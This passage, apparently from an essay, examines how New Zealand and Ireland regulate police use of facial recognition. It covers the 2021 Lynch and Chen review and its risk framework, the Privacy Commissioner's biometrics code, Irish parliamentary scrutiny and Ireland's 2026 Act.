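The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) requires an organisation to show that biometric processing is effective and that a less risky method would not work as well. The organisation must also adopt reasonable safeguards and have good grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate, taking into account the privacy risks, the benefits and the cultural effects on Māori. If only the organisation benefits, the benefit must outweigh the risk "to a substantial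 degree". An organisation that cannot yet show that the technology is effective may run a trial for six months and extend it once for up to another six.

This is close to what the authors wanted from privacy impact assessments. The code also counts as privacy risks three problems they had raised: bias, the gradual expansion of a system's purposes, and people being deterred from exercising their rights. But organisations do not have to publish their proportionality assessments.

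The code excludes genetic material, so it does not cover DNA. The authors had wanted special protection for DNA, faces and fingerprints, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Research raises human rights concerns as facial recognition technology use expands*. The code also does not create a separate biometrics commissioner.

Police must follow the code, but they need not tell people that they are collecting biometric information if telling them would prejudice an investigation. They also assess for themselves whether a use is proportionate, although people can complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The code does not limit police use of facial recognition technology in public to serious crime or require independent authorisation. The Commissioner must begin a review of the code by 3 November 2028.

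## Police use of facial recognition in New Zealand and Ireland

In early 2020, staff in one section of New Zealand Police tried Clearview AI, a face-search app. Its maker had copied pictures from millions of websites without asking the people in them. A user uploads a photograph, and the app returns other pictures of the same person and their sources. Police never used it in an investigation. They decided it was too inaccurate, probably because Clearview had too few New Zealand faces. The test became public only through official information requests, and police responded by setting up a programme to check new technology before adopting it.

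As part of that programme, in April 2021 police commissioned Lynch and Andrew Chen, then a research fellow at the University of Auckland, to review FRT. Chen's doctoral research was on using cameras to track people and on protecting their privacy. The review was meant to take six months, according to New Zealand Police's *Police engages experts to better understand facial recognition technology* (2021). Lynch and Chen finished it in November, and police published it in December.

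Lynch and Chen based *Facial Recognition Technology* on earlier research, police documents and interviews with staff from 12 business areas, including criminal investigations, legal services and the privacy team. They asked all interviewees the same basic questions, such as which tools they used, who had access and what worried them. They also met two companies that connect police to other people's cameras. Interviewees could check a draft for accuracy.

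Lynch and Chen concluded that police could use BriefCam, a program that searches video, to find faces in recorded footage, though they had rarely done so. The consultancy Taylor Fry had earlier reported that police were not using facial recognition in the program.

### What the review found

Lynch and Chen found no evidence that police were using live facial recognition or formally planning to. Some officers used facial recognition to unlock their phones. A specialist crime unit had BriefCam, which can reduce hundreds of hours of footage to a few clips showing a known person. The new police image database, which Lynch had criticised in 2020, was not yet running.

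The plans for that database had become more cautious. Only five trained examiners would run searches, on formal request, and they might see the 20 best matches instead of 100. They would search firearms licence photographs only if the incident involved a firearm. Police had also changed the licence application form to warn that they might use the photograph for other law enforcement purposes, but this did not notify people who had already supplied one.

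Police had no central way of monitoring the photographs officers took on their work phones. Police said they owned no cameras in public spaces, but they could watch live feeds from cameras belonging to councils and businesses, some of which might run FRT themselves. The authors wanted police to follow the same rules whoever owned the system, so that they could not use a shop's software to avoid the limits on their own.

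There was little evidence that live FRT helped police. The authors found few peer-reviewed studies of whether FRT achieved its aims in policing. Success stories were mostly anecdotal and often did not show whether other leads had solved the case. Evaluations of British trials had found problems with false matches.

The authors thought that any expansion would affect Māori most. Māori were about 16% of the population, but 38% of the people police took proceedings against and 51% of prisoners. A police database would therefore probably contain a disproportionate number of Māori faces, and a search would be more likely to produce a Māori suspect, rightly or wrongly. The authors found no studies of how accurate the software was on Māori faces. They expected more errors, partly because of traditional facial tattoos, since sisters, for example, might all have the same design on their chins.

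By 2024 Chen was less worried about bias. He said that recent American tests showed no meaningful difference in commercial software's performance between ethnic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use*. Even if this is also true of Māori faces, it does not change who is in the database. According to the 2021 review, the main danger might shift from unfair errors to too much surveillance as the software improved.

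### The risk framework

Lynch and Chen sorted police uses of facial recognition by risk because a complete ban would have covered harmless uses such as unlocking a phone. Police were already drafting ten general tests for new technology, including necessity, fairness and lawfulness. Lynch and Chen's framework adds considerations specific to facial recognition: whether the person has consented, where the images came from, whether the software checks one identity or searches many, who makes the final decision and how serious a mistake would be.

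There are four risk levels, and the lower three resemble those in the 2020 report. Comparing two lawfully obtained images is low-risk. Searching lawfully obtained footage is medium-risk if a trained person makes the final decision. High-risk uses have features such as scanning people in public, acting on results in real time and relying on software of uncertain accuracy. The top level covers uses that are "unacceptable" for the time being, including tracking individuals, building profiles of them and letting officers use FRT without controls or records.

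If police seize a petrol station's recordings under a warrant after a robbery and use facial recognition to look for a known suspect, the risk is medium. They have the footage lawfully, nobody has to react within seconds, and a trained analyst can check each clip. The risk rises if police do not know who the suspect is and search a large database for a name, especially one that combines pictures the state collected for different reasons.

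When police use live facial recognition at a protest, the software scans everyone there, including people of no interest to police. Officers have little time to check an alert before acting on it, and might stop the wrong person. This use is high-risk even if the software works well, because some people may stay away from a protest if they expect police to identify them. It would be unacceptable if police used the results to build profiles of protesters.

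The framework does not say how to classify a use that has features from two risk levels. The prosecution might rely on the match from the petrol station, and the framework lists identification in criminal proceedings as high-risk. It lists the "isolated" use of live FRT at one place and time as medium-risk if police delete the data straight afterwards. Police could describe using live FRT for an afternoon at a protest in those terms. Classifying each use by its most serious feature would close this gap, but it would also make many ordinary searches of footage high-risk.

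### Ten recommendations and a police policy

Lynch and Chen's first recommendation was that police formally pause any consideration of live facial recognition and say so publicly, much as Lynch had proposed in 2020. They said that before considering it again, police should have a strictly necessary purpose, consult the people most likely to be affected and look at less intrusive methods. Police should also address the effects on Māori and children, make sure the technology is accurate and properly overseen, and give victims of errors a way to seek redress. Lynch and Chen warned that police might never meet all these conditions at once.

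The other nine recommendations were about how police manage the technology, and police could carry them out without a change in the law. Police would review which facial images they collect and keep, strengthen ethical checks before adopting a tool, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They would also work with Māori, be more open about FRT and publish a policy on surveillance in public places. Other recommendations covered rules for using other organisations' systems, training in data ethics and regular checks for new technologies.

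Police accepted all ten recommendations, according to New Zealand Police's *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). They promised not to use live FRT until they fully understood its effects, and to consult the public before changing that policy. But they did not set a minimum length for the pause, although the review had suggested one. The review had also advised police to avoid FRT that relies on pictures from the open internet, as Clearview does, but police said they would "continue to assess" it.

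The detailed rules that followed are set out in New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. The version in force in August 2024 allows trained and authorised staff to search images after an event for lawful policing purposes. They can compare a picture of a suspect, victim or missing person with the identity photographs that police hold. A search counts as live unless there is a significant delay between recording the image and searching it. Lynch and Chen had likewise argued that searching footage within seconds or minutes of recording it was really live FRT.

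In the policy, police conclude that the risks of live FRT outweigh its benefits in New Zealand, but a superintendent or more senior officer can authorise a single use if there is an immediate risk to life. The policy also allows covert uses that police do not disclose. It does not limit retrospective searches to serious crime, although Lynch and Chen had asked police to consider such a threshold.

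Oversight is mostly internal. Units that use FRT report statistics to a police committee once a year. Biometric Update reported that RNZ contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act and said that in New Zealand "the police audit themselves". Chen, by then the police's chief advisor on technology assurance, said his team would check on the units at least once a year. He also said that FRT was only an investigative tool and not reliable enough to use as evidence.

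Police were still not using live FRT in 2026, and they now also have to follow the Privacy Commissioner's biometrics code.

### Regulation or a ban

Lynch argued for regulation in her 2022 essay "Beyond the Ban" and compared countries' rules in a 2024 article. "Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology", her chapter with Campbell in a 2024 Cambridge handbook, argues that the law can prohibit unacceptable uses of the technology and still allow less dangerous ones. Lynch and Campbell want a statute that explicitly authorises public bodies to use it, with a code of practice, independent approval of operations and a strong regulator. Their model for the regulator is Scotland's biometrics commissioner, who reviews how police handle biometric data and has issued a code for them.

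In the chapter, Lynch and Campbell also discuss the limits of the arrangement Lynch had helped create with New Zealand Police. They describe the 2021 review and the police's response to it as self-governance. They suspect that police forces restrain themselves as much out of concern for public opinion as on principle, and point out that voluntary guidelines give people no way to seek redress. A police force can also change its own policy more easily than a parliament can change a statute.

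Supporters of a ban doubt that legal limits would last. Once police have the software, a large collection of faces and access to cameras, each new use is easy to add and looks like a small step from the one before. Harmless uses can lead to harmful ones by getting people used to the technology. A citizens' panel in Britain raised this concern, and Lynch and Chen quoted it. The police's plan to search firearms licence photographs is a good example of such expansion.

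Lynch responds that a blanket ban would also stop useful, low-risk uses, such as checking passports at the border or searching footage that an officer would otherwise have to watch. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but banning only live facial recognition, or only searches for unknown people, would stop few of those uses. Her case against a narrower ban relies on independent approval and a strong regulator to stop police from going further. A ban has a similar weakness, though, because a later government can repeal it.

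Lynch opposes a blanket ban but is sceptical of live facial recognition. She told Sweetland in *Dr Nessa Lynch*, a Policing Insight interview, that it is "a choice, not a zero-sum game" and that police may be able to get the same results in other ways.

### Evidence to the Irish parliament

In December 2023 Ireland's justice minister sent a draft law on police use of facial recognition to a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The draft would have let gardaí search existing images for people connected with listed serious offences, with written approval from a chief superintendent. Lynch made a written submission and gave evidence on 13 February 2024, three days before her employment with New Zealand Police ended. The committee listed her under her university posts in Cork and Wellington. The Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the General Scheme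 of the Garda Síochána* (2024) summarises the arguments without attributing them to individual witnesses.

The clearest opposition came from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and Digital Rights Ireland. Their *Opening statement to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Justice* (2024) argued that police use of facial recognition affected rights including privacy, protest and freedom of expression. The ICCL wanted the government to reconsider the whole idea, calling the technology unreliable and discriminatory and saying it could enable mass surveillance (Connolly, 2024). The two groups' *Submission to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Justice* (2024) said the draft was unlawful because it conflicted with the EU directive on police data and with two judgments of the EU's highest court.

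Some of the evidence on accuracy was less useful than it looked. One submission said that police in Wales had scanned more than 508,000 faces, with an "inaccuracy rate" of 88% and over 3,000 people wrongly identified. But 3,000 is only about 0.6% of the faces scanned, so 88% is presumably the share of alerts that were wrong. The Welsh figures were also less relevant to the Irish draft because it covered only retrospective searches.

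Supporters of facial recognition cited American tests in which one algorithm was over 99% accurate for every group. Its worst false match rate was 0.71%, for West African women aged 65 to 99. At that rate, comparing one such woman with 1,000 others would produce about seven false matches.

Opponents argued more convincingly that retrospective searches could be as intrusive as live ones. Police can search years of stored footage and work out where someone lives, whom they meet and which protests they attend. Supporters replied that software could also protect privacy, because officers would no longer have to watch everyone else in the footage.

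The committee made 32 recommendations but did not reject the bill. It called for approval of each use by a judge or an independent authority, a fixed delay before police could search new footage, and an annual independent audit. It also asked for clarity about databases, because the draft allowed comparisons with them but the Garda Commissioner had said, "It is not our intention to run images against a database".

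### The 2026 Act

Ireland's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* became law on 16 July 2026 and takes effect when the justice minister orders it. It lets gardaí use software to find people in material from the investigation they are working on. For example, they could take a man's face from one camera and look for him in footage from the rest of the street. The Act does not authorise them to compare his face with a database of named people, so the software can help them work out where he went but not directly who he is. New Zealand Police, who have a policy but no statute of this kind, can do both kinds of search.

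Part of the Act matches what Lynch and Campbell recommended. The Act gives police explicit authority and requires a code of practice. The Garda Commissioner must assess the code's effect on human rights and consult five bodies, and both houses of parliament must approve the code. A member of Garda staff must review the results before police rely on them. Police need reasonable grounds to suspect the person they are looking for, unless that person is missing or a victim. This rule is clearer than the one in Lynch's 2020 report.

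But no one outside the police has to approve a search. The 2023 draft required a chief superintendent's approval, but the Act does not. Lynch and Campbell wanted an independent body or person to approve each operation as necessary and proportionate, whereas the Act presumes that a search is both if police follow the Act and the code. A judge will review how the system works and report to the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, at least once a year. These reviews could expose a pattern of misuse, but only after it has happened.

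The limits are also looser than in the draft. Gardaí can use the software for any arrestable offence, meaning one with a possible sentence of five years or more. That includes theft, so it could cover shoplifting. When helping a foreign police force, they can use it for any criminal offence. The Act defines a retrospective search only as one that is not "in real time", without the fixed delay the committee wanted. The code must set time limits, and could still rule out searches of footage only minutes old.

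Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reported in June 2026 that critics thought the bill was unclear and might conflict with the EU's AI Act. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* also objected to amendments that the justice department introduced late in the parliamentary term.

The Irish government plans a second law that would allow both retrospective and live identification (Government of Ireland, *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures Government approval to publish legislation to enable Gardaí*). Supporters of a ban could reasonably see this as the expansion they warned about. Lynch could reply that the government at least has to ask parliament for the new powers, which New Zealand Police would not need to do.

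### Independence

Lynch joined New Zealand Police less than three months after they published her review. Chen later became their chief advisor on technology assurance and has since defended the facial recognition policy in public. Lynch left the police in 2024, and University College Cork lists her as chair of the police's expert panel, which may have to advise on any proposal for live facial recognition.

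Lynch and Chen declared the interests they had in 2021. Lynch listed her roles with three government groups that dealt with data or biometrics. Chen belonged to the Privacy Foundation, which had called for stricter rules on biometrics, and to a board that reviewed data science at the immigration service. Both said the views in the review were their own.

Police commissioned the review and published it in full. Their terms of reference included "dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance", but the review also covered things that police might have preferred to avoid. It said that staff rarely mentioned any human right other than privacy, and that police might not be checking their records of who used community cameras. It also noted that police had missed a deadline for answering one of the reviewers' information requests.

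New Zealand Police excludes industry representatives from the expert panel because their presence could look like a conflict of interest, according to its *Q&A*. Outsiders can compare the advice police publish with the position Lynch took in 2021.

Lynch is a member of the Policing and Community Safety Authority, one of the five bodies that the Garda Commissioner must consult on the code of practice under the Irish Act.
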